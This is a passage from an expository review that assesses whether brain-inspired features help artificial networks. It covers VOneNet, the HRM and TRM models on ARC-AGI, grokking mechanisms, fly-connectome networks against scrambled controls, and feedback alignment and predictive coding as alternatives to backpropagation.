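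VOneNet was designed for robustness. An adversarial attack makes a change to an image that a person would hardly notice but that causes a network to misclassify it. Under a set of such attacks, VOneNet's accuracy was about 51%, compared with about 16% for the ordinary network. On images with common corruptions such as blur, accuracy rose only from 39% to 40%, and on clean images it fell from 76% to 72%. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images, did about as well against attacks but worse on corrupted and clean images. Averaged over attacks and corruptions, VOneNet was 18 percentage points ahead of the ordinary network and 3 ahead of the best rival defence.

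Later work makes this result look less impressive. In 2021 several of the same researchers described the gain on corrupted images as small, and found that different versions of the V1 model helped with different corruptions. They got a large improvement only by combining several networks. The attacks in the original study were also weak. Its "maximum per pixel" attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, while RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, allows 4/255 on the same images. The leading RobustBench entries in 2024 relied on adversarial training of large modern networks, without a simulated cortex.

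Noise was an important part of VOneNet's defence, but engineers had already used noise to defend classifiers without drawing on biology. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label is used. Its designers can prove that small changes to the image will not alter the result. VOneNet helped the network it was added to, but the benefit did not depend on biology alone.

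### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a small network with an explicitly biological design attracted a lot of attention. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that their model, HRM, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%.

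Wang and colleagues argued from the brain's hierarchy, in which higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and from its slow and fast rhythms. HRM has two modules, both small transformers. The fast module updates its state z_L several times, using the puzzle x and the slow module's state z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

The slow module then updates once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

After a few such cycles, the network produces an answer from z_H. According to Wang and colleagues, the slow module plans and the fast one works out the details.

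A second, outer loop surrounds these cycles. During training, the computer compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and runs the network again from the states it has just reached, up to 16 times. If the first pass on a Sudoku leaves twenty cells wrong, for example, the second pass starts from that attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The network thus learns to improve an existing attempt, which is easier than learning to produce a perfect solution in one step.

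### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and analysed its components. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), gives scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 32% is lower than the score originally published for HRM but still impressive for such a small network.

The hierarchy contributed little to HRM's performance. ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, left everything else unchanged and did no extra tuning. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two scored the same with a single pass of the outer loop. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

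The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training, which improved the network's first attempt. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass.

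Some of HRM's score also came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles it was tested on, though not on the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM was largely learning each puzzle's rule separately, which is a legitimate method but not much like planning.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and dropped the biological rationale. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. She treats the slow state, y, as the current answer and the fast state, z, as a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times from the puzzle, the answer and the old scratchpad, then updates the answer once. It runs this cycle three times before each correction and can make up to 16 corrections. Each correction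 therefore follows 42 layers of computation (3 cycles × 7 updates × 2 layers), though the network stores weights for only two layers.

With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. On difficult 30 × 30 mazes, TRM scored 85.3% and HRM scored 74.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations used Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles.

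| Network | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with a separate scratchpad for each repetition | 77.6% |
| TRM with self-attention, as in a transformer | 74.7% |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |

The last row is the most interesting because it concerns how HRM learns from its errors. HRM sends the error back through only the final update of each module, instead of through all the steps that led to it. Wang and colleagues defended this partly on the grounds that it saves memory and that a brain is unlikely to store and replay its whole recent history. Their mathematical justification requires the states to have settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that they generally have not. Sending the error back through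 a full round of seven updates raised TRM's score by 31 points, so the more brain-like shortcut appears to be the main reason HRM did worse on this task.

Keeping two states helped TRM, but they can serve as an answer and a scratchpad without forming a cortical hierarchy. Other design choices had nothing to do with the brain. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku replaced self-attention with a simpler layer suited to small grids, but it solved no mazes. The version with self-attention still beat HRM on Sudoku by about 20 points.

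Jolicoeur-Martineau was promoting a rival design, so independent evidence is useful. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared the released HRM with four other networks of broadly similar size, trained on the same Sudokus. Transformers that repeatedly refined a single state did about as well as HRM, and one did slightly better, while networks that did not refine their answers got stuck. Rodrigues and Kang also swapped internal states between puzzles to find where HRM kept its developing solution. In Sudoku it was mainly in the slow state, but in mazes the fast state carried the intermediate path, so a fixed division between planner and worker does not fit both tasks.

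Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a substantial part of TRM's score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. A model with a loop can also succeed on one size of puzzle without learning a general method. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on 9 × 9 Sudokus solved 64% of new 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the much easier 4 × 4 puzzles.

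ARC Prize gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards. The scores are now out of date, and even in 2025 much larger systems did better. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for a purpose-built system based on the language model Grok-4. The comparison between HRM and TRM still matters because it shows how people can credit a network's success to its biological inspiration when the network works for other reasons.

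### Seven mechanisms and delayed generalisation

Grokking is what researchers call it when a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right long afterwards, as sometimes happens. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) tested whether seven mechanisms borrowed from the brain could shorten the delay. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and each mechanism could be switched on or off separately. Leon ran every combination 20 times, using the same set of random starting points for each combination.

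Two of the seven mechanisms, homeostasis and structural plasticity, mattered most. Homeostasis adjusts each hidden unit's threshold to keep the unit active on about 12% of examples. If a unit is active on half of them, its threshold rises by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.12) = 0.0038 at that update, and if it is active too rarely, its threshold falls. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest 35% of the connections into the hidden layer and repeats this selection every ten epochs (passes through the training examples). The other five mechanisms adjust inputs, responses or thresholds to suit the current example, make units inhibit one another, or penalise units for behaving alike.

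In the first task, each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first three. The network has to learn to ignore the other 37.

| Mechanisms switched on | Epochs until every test answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Structural plasticity only | 43 |
| Homeostasis and structural plasticity | 22 |
| All except structural plasticity | 53 |
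| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except lateral inhibition and the penalty for similarity | 17 |

All seven mechanisms together saved 119 epochs, and the two main ones account for 115 of those. Lateral inhibition again added nothing, though Leon used a crude version in which every unit inhibits all the others equally.

The second task was a noisy form of XOR with 40,000 inputs, 200 training examples and 5% of the training labels wrong. Without any of the mechanisms, the network never reached 90% on new examples in 5,000 steps. With homeostasis alone it reached a perfect score after 2,571 steps, and with all seven mechanisms together it did so after 2,310. These runs kept every connection. When Leon repeated them with only 35% of connections, the network could reach 90% without homeostasis. But with homeostasis already on, sparse connections delayed a perfect score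 in 16 of 17 comparisons, so a mechanism that helps on its own can slow learning when combined with another.

This is a careful ablation, but the tasks are tiny and the baseline is questionable. Leon's review of earlier work describes weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks weights during training, as essential to when grokking happens, yet the experiments used only one value of it for each task. A better-tuned ordinary network might have narrowed the gap. When Leon tried Adam, a more recent training method than the one in the main experiments, the results were substantially different and generally worse. The reported times also average only the runs that reached the target, which can make a combination that often fails look better than it is.

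Structural plasticity here is also an engineering method called magnitude pruning, which makes networks smaller by keeping the largest weights and dropping the rest. Leon switched the mask on and off but did not compare it with a random mask of the same density, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether any effect came from which connections were kept or just from having fewer of them.

### Sorting the outcomes

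The results fall into three groups, although some features belong partly to two.

| Outcome | Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature helped | Homeostasis | Faster generalisation on both grokking tasks |
| The feature helped | Simulated V1 | Better resistance to weak attacks, with some loss on clean images |
| The feature helped | Tree-like dendritic wiring | A modest advantage over random sparse wiring |
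| A simpler equivalent did as well, or nearly | Dendrites as a way to save weights | Random sparse networks came close |
| A simpler equivalent did as well, or nearly | HRM's fast and slow modules | Single-state transformers matched them, and TRM did better with one network |
| The gain vanished | Lateral inhibition | No benefit in VGG or on Leon's first task |

The first group may be too large, since a feature can stay in it simply because no one has yet tried the obvious substitute. Nobody in these studies tested homeostasis or the simulated V1 as hard as ARC Prize tested HRM. Biology was still useful in the second group if the brain suggested an idea that engineers then simplified. For example, the dendritic networks led Chavlis and Poirazi to a good sparse design without a search through the vast number of possible ones.

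### Missing failures and larger networks

Published results probably overstate how much biological features help. A researcher who adds a feature and sees no improvement has little to publish and may try another without reporting the first. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a useless feature, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing gain by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will see such a gain, and that laboratory is the most likely to write a paper. In the cases above, the original designers reported the gains from HRM and from lateral inhibition, and other researchers found how little those features contributed. These researchers had biases too, since Simonyan and Zisserman and Jolicoeur-Martineau were presenting their own designs. Leon's full list of combinations and Jolicoeur-Martineau's list of failed ideas are more useful than another isolated success would have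 been.

Testing on small datasets creates a further bias, because many of these features work by limiting what a network can fit, which helps when examples are scarce. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers to TRM made it worse, and suspects that 1,000 Sudokus were too few for a larger network. With a million puzzles, keeping the network small might be useless or harmful. Dendritic networks overfit less than ordinary ones on 60,000 small images, but that advantage could also shrink with more data.

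Chavlis and Poirazi expect the dendrites' advantage to grow with task difficulty, because it was largest on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset. Their data are equally consistent with the fully connected baseline getting worse as images get more complicated. Comparing dendritic and ordinary layers inside a convolutional network or transformer, at several sizes and with equal computation, would separate the two explanations.

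## Networks wired like a fly's brain, and their scrambled controls

Some researchers copy the brain's wiring as a whole instead of adding one feature at a time. They start from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, which specialists build by tracing neurons through electron-microscope images. Most of this work uses the fruit fly because it has some of the most complete maps. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues mapped a larva's brain, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses, in *The connectome of an insect brain*. Januszewski and Jain presented a map of an adult male's brain and central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (September 2026).

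### From a map to a network

An engineer turns a connectome into an artificial network by making each neuron a unit and each connection a weight, and holding every other possible weight at zero. The male fly's connectome has about 25.6 million connections. If every unit connected to every other, there would be almost 28 billion, so 99.9% of the possible weights stay at zero.

Because the connections form loops, the network runs in steps. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, update each unit's state h by the rule

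new h = (1 − α)·h + α·tanh(u + s)

where u is any input from outside, s is the weighted sum of the states of the units that connect to it, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. They set α to 0.5, so half of the old state survives each step. If a unit's state is 0.4 and its inputs add up to 1, its new state is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.58.

The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but this is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. To tell whether a connection excites or inhibits, one also needs to know its neurotransmitter. An engineer can use the synapse counts as fixed weights, or keep only the pattern of connections and let training find the strengths. Cho and colleagues took the second approach and also ignored the neurotransmitters, so a connection that excites in the fly may inhibit in their network.

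### What a scrambled control keeps

A fly-wired network may do well for reasons that have nothing to do with the fly, so it needs to be compared with a matched control that has different wiring. The conclusion depends on how different that wiring is. The simplest control has the same number of units and connections but places the connections at random. In the male fly's map, each neuron has about 153 incoming connections on average. In a random network of that size, nearly every unit would have between 115 and 190, whereas a real brain has hubs with far more and many neurons with far fewer. A win over this control might only mean that hubs are useful, and an engineer can add hubs without copying the fly's wiring.

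Degree-preserving rewiring is stricter. It scrambles the connections while each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links. A computer picks two connections at random and exchanges their targets. Suppose that nodes A and B connect to each other in both directions, and so do C and D. Swapping the targets of A→B and C→D gives:

| Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|
| A→B | A→D |
| B→A | B→A |
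| C→D | C→B |
| D→C | D→C |

Every node still sends one connection and receives one, but the two separate pairs have become a single ring, A→D→C→B→A. A signal that leaves A now passes through all the other nodes and returns after four steps instead of two. If the original wiring does better than the ring, the number of links per node can't be the reason.

The computer has to repeat the swap many times, because random picks hit some connections repeatedly and miss others. One swap per connection leaves about 14% of connections unmoved, while five move almost all of them. Even if the fly-wired network outperforms a thoroughly rewired one, that shows only that something beyond the number of connections matters. It might be two-way connections, clusters or the length of the routes between inputs and outputs.

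### The Biological Processing Unit

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, used the larval connectome with its connection strengths frozen as well. They combined the synapses between pairs of neurons into about 65,000 weights and made the inhibitory ones negative. They trained only the weights that carry an input to the 430 sensory neurons and those that read an answer from the 218 output neurons. The connectome mixes the input in many nonlinear ways, and the trained output weights select the useful mixtures. Engineers call such a fixed network a reservoir and usually wire it at random.

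The Biological Processing Unit, or BPU, correctly classified 98% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 58% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. A comparison network with the same number of trained weights, and frozen random weights between its two hidden layers, scored 97% and 52%. It lacked the BPU's loops, hubs and sparse wiring, any of which could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues did not test a scrambled connectome. The BPU's score on CIFAR-10 is also well below the 87% to 89% that a four-layer convolutional network reached in 2012.

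Much of the learning takes place outside the fly's wiring. A digit image has 784 pixels, so connecting it to 430 sensory neurons takes about 337,000 trained weights, five times as many as the connectome contains.

Yu and colleagues also enlarged the connectome up to fivefold with artificial neurons. They drew the new connections at random while preserving statistics such as the spread of connections per neuron and how densely the sensory, internal and output groups connect to each other. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, which they credit to scaling up the biological design. But at five times the original size, the real wiring covers only one twenty-fifth of the possible connections, and the rest is generated statistically. The same method could have produced a purely artificial network of the original size, which would have been a good scrambled control.

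Another experiment fed images into the network through the neurons of one sense at a time. When there were few training examples, the network did better with images fed through 26 neurons concerned with breathing than through 29 concerned with sight. Yu and colleagues suggest that the visual circuits may be immature in a larva only six hours old. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the network classifies images by using circuits that evolved for seeing.

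### Chess and the "ten times" claim

The same frozen connectome also solved chess puzzles, where an answer counts only if every move is right. A version with 232,912 trained parameters solved 59% of the puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. According to the abstract, the result for 10,000 games is nearly ten times better than that of a transformer of any size.

A trained network processed each position before it reached the fly's neurons. This network received the board as a graph in which every potential move was a link between two squares, labelled with features such as whether the move was legal or a capture. The transformers received positions as text and had to learn how the pieces move. The tenfold advantage could therefore come largely from how Yu and colleagues presented the board.

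They then built a version with about 2 million parameters and a convolutional network in front of the connectome, which beat a transformer of the same size. They reached their best score, 91.7%, by adding minimax search, a method Claude Shannon described for chess in 1950. Their search looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and assumes that each side chooses its best option. With it, the model beat a 9-million-parameter transformer that had no such search. They didn't try replacing the fly's wiring with any other in the chess experiments, so we can't tell from them whether the wiring contributed anything.

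The website i-SCOOP reports that Joshua Vogelstein, a co-founder of the AI company Flourish, co-authored a paper showing that a fly's network is "roughly ten times more efficient than a transformer". The site does not name the paper, but the source is probably the BPU study, which Vogelstein co-authored and whose abstract contains the tenfold figure. That figure compares accuracy after training on 10,000 games. It could support a claim about learning from little data, though only with the reservations above, but not a claim about energy, which the study did not measure.

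### Four comparisons from 2026

Several teams, including Cho and colleagues, have since compared a fly's wiring with scrambled versions of it. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) used a model of the fly's visual system. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an adult brain's wiring to steer a simulated body. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected an adult brain's wiring to a model of the fly's eye.

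| Study | Task | Real wiring | Scrambled wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhiman | Direction of a moving edge (error) | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition (accuracy) | 92.77% | 67.93% |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching scenes to descriptions (accuracy) | 61.59% | 44.17% |
| Jin and colleagues | Walking through a sharp turn (error) | 8.3° | 13.6° |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Circles or stars (accuracy) | 64% | 70% |

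Networks with the fly's real wiring performed better than scrambled controls in three comparisons, worse in one and about the same in one. The results differ partly because the studies scrambled the wiring in different ways and trained the networks for very different lengths of time.

### An advantage that disappeared

Dhiman first reproduced an apparent advantage for the fly's wiring. The real network and a random one both started from weights already trained on the real wiring, which unfairly favored the real network. After five training steps, the real network's error was 0.514 and the random one's was 0.698. When both started from the same untrained weights, the random network did slightly better, by 0.002. The real network's units were still a little less active, which might have meant a more efficient design, but this difference also disappeared in a comparison with a degree-preserving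 control, a random network that keeps each unit's number of connections.

Dhiman concludes that reported advantages of this kind largely disappear under fair controls. The experiment shows how a poor control can create an advantage, but it trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps, all on the same 12 stimuli, which is too short to show that wiring makes no difference to learning. The network outputs a direction as the cosine and sine of an angle. If the error is averaged over these two numbers, as is usual, a network that always output zero for both would have a mean squared error of 0.5. An error of 0.516 would then mean that neither network had yet learned to tell directions apart.

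The degree-preserving controls were also only partly scrambled. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of about 1.5 million connections, or 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two thirds of the real wiring stayed in place. The fully random network does not have this problem, and it also matched the real one when both had a fair start.

### Addition and simple descriptions

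Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections, and trained their networks for much longer. For the addition task, they used pairs of numbers that added up to no more than 100. They trained the network on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 792 others. If 38 + 45 was in the training set, 45 + 38 could not be in the test set.

Results varied a lot from run to run, but even the weakest of four runs on the real wiring scored 78.8%, while eight runs on three scrambled networks averaged 67.9%.

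In the language task, the network received signals through the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. It learned to describe them with a vocabulary of 100 words. Each test used two scenes with the same events in opposite orders, and a description of each. To pass, the network had to give both correct pairings of scene and description a higher probability than both incorrect ones. Random guessing would pass one time in six.

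The real wiring did better than scrambled wiring at all four placements of the word inputs and outputs that Cho and colleagues tried. At one placement, they compared it with 20 scrambled networks. The real wiring scored 71.4%, and the best scrambled network scored 58.9%. The average lead was 25 points at this placement and 17 points over all four, perhaps because Cho and colleagues had developed their settings at this one. All the networks used the same settings, so separate tuning might have helped the scrambled ones.

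This is good evidence that the fly's wiring contains something useful beyond the number of links per neuron. In the real network, 30% of connections have a counterpart running in the opposite direction. Scrambling cut this to 0.5%, as the four-node swap does on a small scale. Two-way connections might help a network retain a signal and so remember which of two events came first. If so, an engineer could simply add them to a random network. Scrambling also shortened the average route from the leg sensors to the outputs from 2.5 steps to 1.4. Cho and colleagues propose controls that preserve two-way connections, clusters or route lengths, and these could show which property matters.

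The results are much less impressive by the task standard. With 25.6 million learned weights, the network still got 7% of its sums wrong. Cho and colleagues also tried a fully connected recurrent network with about the same number of weights but only 5,058 units. It scored 8.7% on the language task, which is below chance, so it evidently failed to learn the task. A well-tuned small transformer would have been a more useful comparison.

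### Steering a simulated fly

Jin and colleagues chose a task closer to what a fly's brain does. Their network, FlyGM, controls a fly in a physics simulation. It first learned to imitate an existing controller, an ordinary layered network, and then improved by trial and error. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of one. The connections and their strengths stay fixed, while training adjusts some settings for each neuron and a small network that updates all the neurons.

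Jin and colleagues measured how far the fly's body pointed away from the correct direction. The table gives the errors for walking at 3 centimetres per second, straight ahead or while turning at 7 radians per second.

| Network | Straight | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, strengths from synapse counts | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Real wiring, equal strengths | 5.9° | 11.0° |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, equal strengths | 7.8° | 13.6° |
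| Fully random wiring, equal strengths | 11.3° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.2° | 13.9° |

How much the fly's wiring seems to help depends heavily on the control. Compared with the fully random network, it appears to reduce the turning error by 117 degrees. The degree-preserving network, which has none of the fly's specific pathways, achieves most of the same reduction.

Jin and colleagues' main comparison is between a network with real wiring and real connection strengths and one with scrambled wiring and equal strengths, so both wiring and strengths change at once. On the turn, the real network's advantage is 5.3 degrees. About half of it disappears when the real network also has equal strengths. The other half, and most of the smaller advantage on a straight path, comes from the pattern of connections.

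FlyGM also beat the ordinary layered network, even though that network had more parameters. But FlyGM takes longer to compute each step and uses more memory, so an engineer with limited time might do better with a larger or better-tuned ordinary network. FlyGM also copies only part of the fly's control system. Its map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs, so a trained output network does that work instead.

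### When random wiring wins

Correig-Fraga and colleagues used the model eye to convert images of circles and stars into signals, which they fed to a network wired like the fly's brain. They read the answer from the average activity of the Kenyon cells, neurons in a part of the brain involved in learning. Training could weaken a connection but could not strengthen it beyond the limit set by its synapse count. The network classified 64% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

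The comparison networks differ in how much of the brain's physical economy they keep. Correig-Fraga and colleagues estimate the cost of a connection by multiplying the distance between the two cell bodies by the number of synapses. Five synapses between neurons 0.1 millimetres apart cost the same as one synapse between neurons 0.5 millimetres apart. They built four kinds of control:

| Control | How they made it | Total wiring | Accuracy compared with the fly's |
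|---|---|---|---|
| Freely rewired | Each neuron keeps its number of outgoing connections but gets random targets | Much greater | Higher |
| Pruned | The same, then random removal of connections until the total matches the fly's | Equal | Higher |
| Shuffled by distance | Synapses move only between pairs of neurons that are about equally far apart | Equal | Slightly lower |
| Shuffled synapse counts | Each neuron keeps its partners, but its synapse counts move between partners at similar distances | About equal | Slightly lower |

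The networks ranked in the same order when they judged which of two colours had more dots. Every network scored almost 100% at telling blue from yellow, so that task was too easy to rank them.

Correig-Fraga and colleagues write in their abstract that at matched wiring cost, the biological network "consistently yields higher accuracy". The pruned networks contradict this, as the researchers acknowledge in their results, because they have the same total wiring as the fly's network and still do better. The study supports a narrower claim, that the fly's wiring beats networks with both the same total wiring and the same mix of short and long connections. A brain may have good reasons to keep that mix, since long connections are hard to grow and take a lot of resources to maintain. But those reasons have to come from biology, because the total amount of wiring does not explain the mix.

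The random networks may do well partly because the model stops after three steps. They have many long connections, so almost all their neurons become active by the second step, while activity in the fly's wiring spreads gradually from the eye. Cho and colleagues' scrambled networks also had shorter routes from the leg sensors, but they did worse than the real wiring at addition, where each sum took 64 steps. Running the eye model for longer with every kind of wiring would show whether the fly's network can match the random ones when given more time.

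The result fits the idea that brains give up some performance to save resources on wiring. Cho and colleagues describe a similar finding by McAllister and others, in which small pieces of fly wiring performed about as well as random networks, but did better relative to the resources their connections required and were more robust to the loss of neurons. In ordinary software, a connection doesn't take more resources because the two neurons are far apart in the fly, so an engineer has no reason to accept the fly's compromise.

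Exact wiring may also matter for some properties of a network but not others. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) attributes the network's overall response to the number and strength of its connections, but attributes how inputs are routed to the exact wiring. A test that measures only one of these properties could easily miss how wiring affects the other.

### Borrowing the layout without the connections

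An engineer can also copy the general plan of a fly's visual system without copying its individual connections. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) does this with FlyVision. FlyVision processes an image in two parallel branches, modelled on the fly's separate pathways for light turning on and off, and then passes the results through three stages with feedback. Training sets the weights in the usual way.

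FlyVision classified 66.25% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 69.25% for ResNet18, a conventional network. FlyVision had 3.7 million parameters to ResNet18's 11.7 million, but needed about four times as many arithmetic operations per image. It would therefore suit a device with little memory better than one with little computing power. Unlike the BPU, FlyVision is competitive with a respectable image classifier, but it does not use the fly's exact wiring, so its result is little evidence of that wiring's value.

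### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Networks built from connectomes can do things that no animal evolved to do. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers quickly got the male fly's map to run the video game *Doom*, and that it can also play *Super Mario 64*. Nobody would take this as evidence that flies have an innate ability to play video games. People are more tempted to draw biological conclusions when a fly's connectome makes a simulated fly walk, because the behaviour looks right.

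Suppose a worm's connectome drove a simulated fly's body, with trained networks carrying signals in and out. The worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot have evolved to coordinate six of them. If training could still make the fly walk, lifelike movement would not be evidence that a connectome contains the method the animal itself uses to move, because training might have adjusted the rest of the system to use whatever wiring was there.

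The same caution applies to FlyGM. Its ability to walk is very weak evidence of how flies walk, since the ordinary layered network can walk too. Its lead over the rewired network is better evidence, but it only supports the claim that the fly's wiring helps this particular controller learn. To find out whether a fly uses the wiring in the same way, researchers would have to compare the activity of FlyGM's units with recordings from the corresponding neurons in a walking fly, or silence the same neurons in both and check whether their walking is impaired in the same way.

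## Learning rules the brain could use, tested against backpropagation

Nearly all the networks described so far learned by backpropagation, however brain-like their units or wiring. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain learns this way, and researchers have proposed rules that rely on information that could plausibly be available at a synapse. Learning rules are easier to test fairly than dendrites or a connectome, because the control can be the same network trained on the same data with a different rule.

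### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Take a network with two layers of weights and, for simplicity, linear units. The hidden units compute h = W₁x and the outputs are y = W₂h. If t is the correct output, the error is e = t − y, and backpropagation changes the weights by

ΔW₂ = η·e·hᵀ

ΔW₁ = η·(W₂ᵀe)·xᵀ

where η sets the size of the step and ᵀ means exchanging a matrix's rows and columns. The first update is unproblematic. Each output weight changes in proportion to the error at its output and the activity of its hidden unit, and both are available where the connection is.

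The problem is the term W₂ᵀ in the second update. Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 0.5 and −2 to two outputs, whose errors are 1 and 0.3. Its learning signal is 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1. If the second weight were −1, the signal would be 0.2, and the unit's incoming weights would have to change in the opposite direction. A neuron learning this way would need information about the exact strengths of the synapses at the far end of its axon, where it contacts other cells. This requirement is called the weight-transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) points out that chemical signals travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly. A second set of neurons could carry the errors back instead, but their synapses would have to match the forward ones exactly and keep matching them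 as they changed.

Backpropagation also sends errors back without affecting the activity of the units they pass through. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, note that known feedback in the brain does not work like this. Finally, the network has to compute its answer in one phase and pass errors back in another. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no straightforward evidence that the brain has such phases, and *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists the need to store the first phase's activity among backpropagation's biological problems.

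### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues removed the offending term by replacing W₂ᵀ with a matrix B of random numbers that never change:

ΔW₁ = η·(Be)·xᵀ

The feedback sent through B can train the hidden units even though B contains no information about what they do. It only has to point within 90 degrees of backpropagation's signal on average, which is the condition eᵀW₂Be > 0. At the start of training the angle is about 90 degrees, so the feedback is nearly useless. It then improves because the forward weights adapt to B.

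A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why. Let the input and the correct output both be 1, the first weight 0, the second weight 0.1, and η = 0.2. Backpropagation would send the error back through the second weight, which is positive. Suppose B is −1, which has the wrong sign.

| Updates made | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
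| 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.61 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −1.35 | −0.70 | 0.95 |

The wrong feedback makes the first weight negative, so the hidden unit's activity becomes negative too. The second weight learns from that activity and also turns negative. Its sign now matches B's, so the feedback is useful from then on. In larger networks, information about B passes into W₁, then into the hidden activity, then into W₂. The angle between the two signals shrinks but never reaches zero. Lillicrap and colleagues proved that the error converges to a minimum under certain conditions, though they say their explanation of the alignment is incomplete.

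On MNIST's handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an average error of 2.1% over 20 runs, against 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error was still only 2.4% with half of the connections removed from both the forward weights W₂ and the feedback weights B. But feedback alignment solves only the weight-transport problem, since errors still travel along a separate pathway. It also works less well as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*.

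### Predictive coding

Rao and Ballard proposed predictive coding in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex, and other researchers later turned it into a way of training networks. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the standard equations. Each layer l has an activity x_l, which the previous layer tries to predict, and an error

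ε_l = x_l − W_(l−1)·f(x_(l−1))

The network's "energy" is half the sum of all the squared errors. To learn from an example, the computer fixes the first layer at the input and the last at the correct output. It then adjusts the activities in between to reduce the energy, repeating the step

Δx_l = γ·(−ε_l + f′(x_l)∘(W_lᵀε_(l+1)))

where γ is a step size, f′ is the slope of f and ∘ means multiplying element by element. The first term pulls a layer towards what the previous layer predicts, and the second towards whatever would reduce the next layer's error. Once the activities have settled, the weights change by

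ΔW_l = α·ε_(l+1)·f(x_l)ᵀ

where α is the learning rate. For example, take a chain of one input, one linear hidden unit and one output, with both weights equal to 1. An input of 1 gives an output of 1. If the correct output is 0, the hidden activity settles at 0.5, halfway between what the input predicts and what the output requires. Both errors are then −0.5. The first weight changes by α × (−0.5) × 1 and the second by α × (−0.5) × 0.5.

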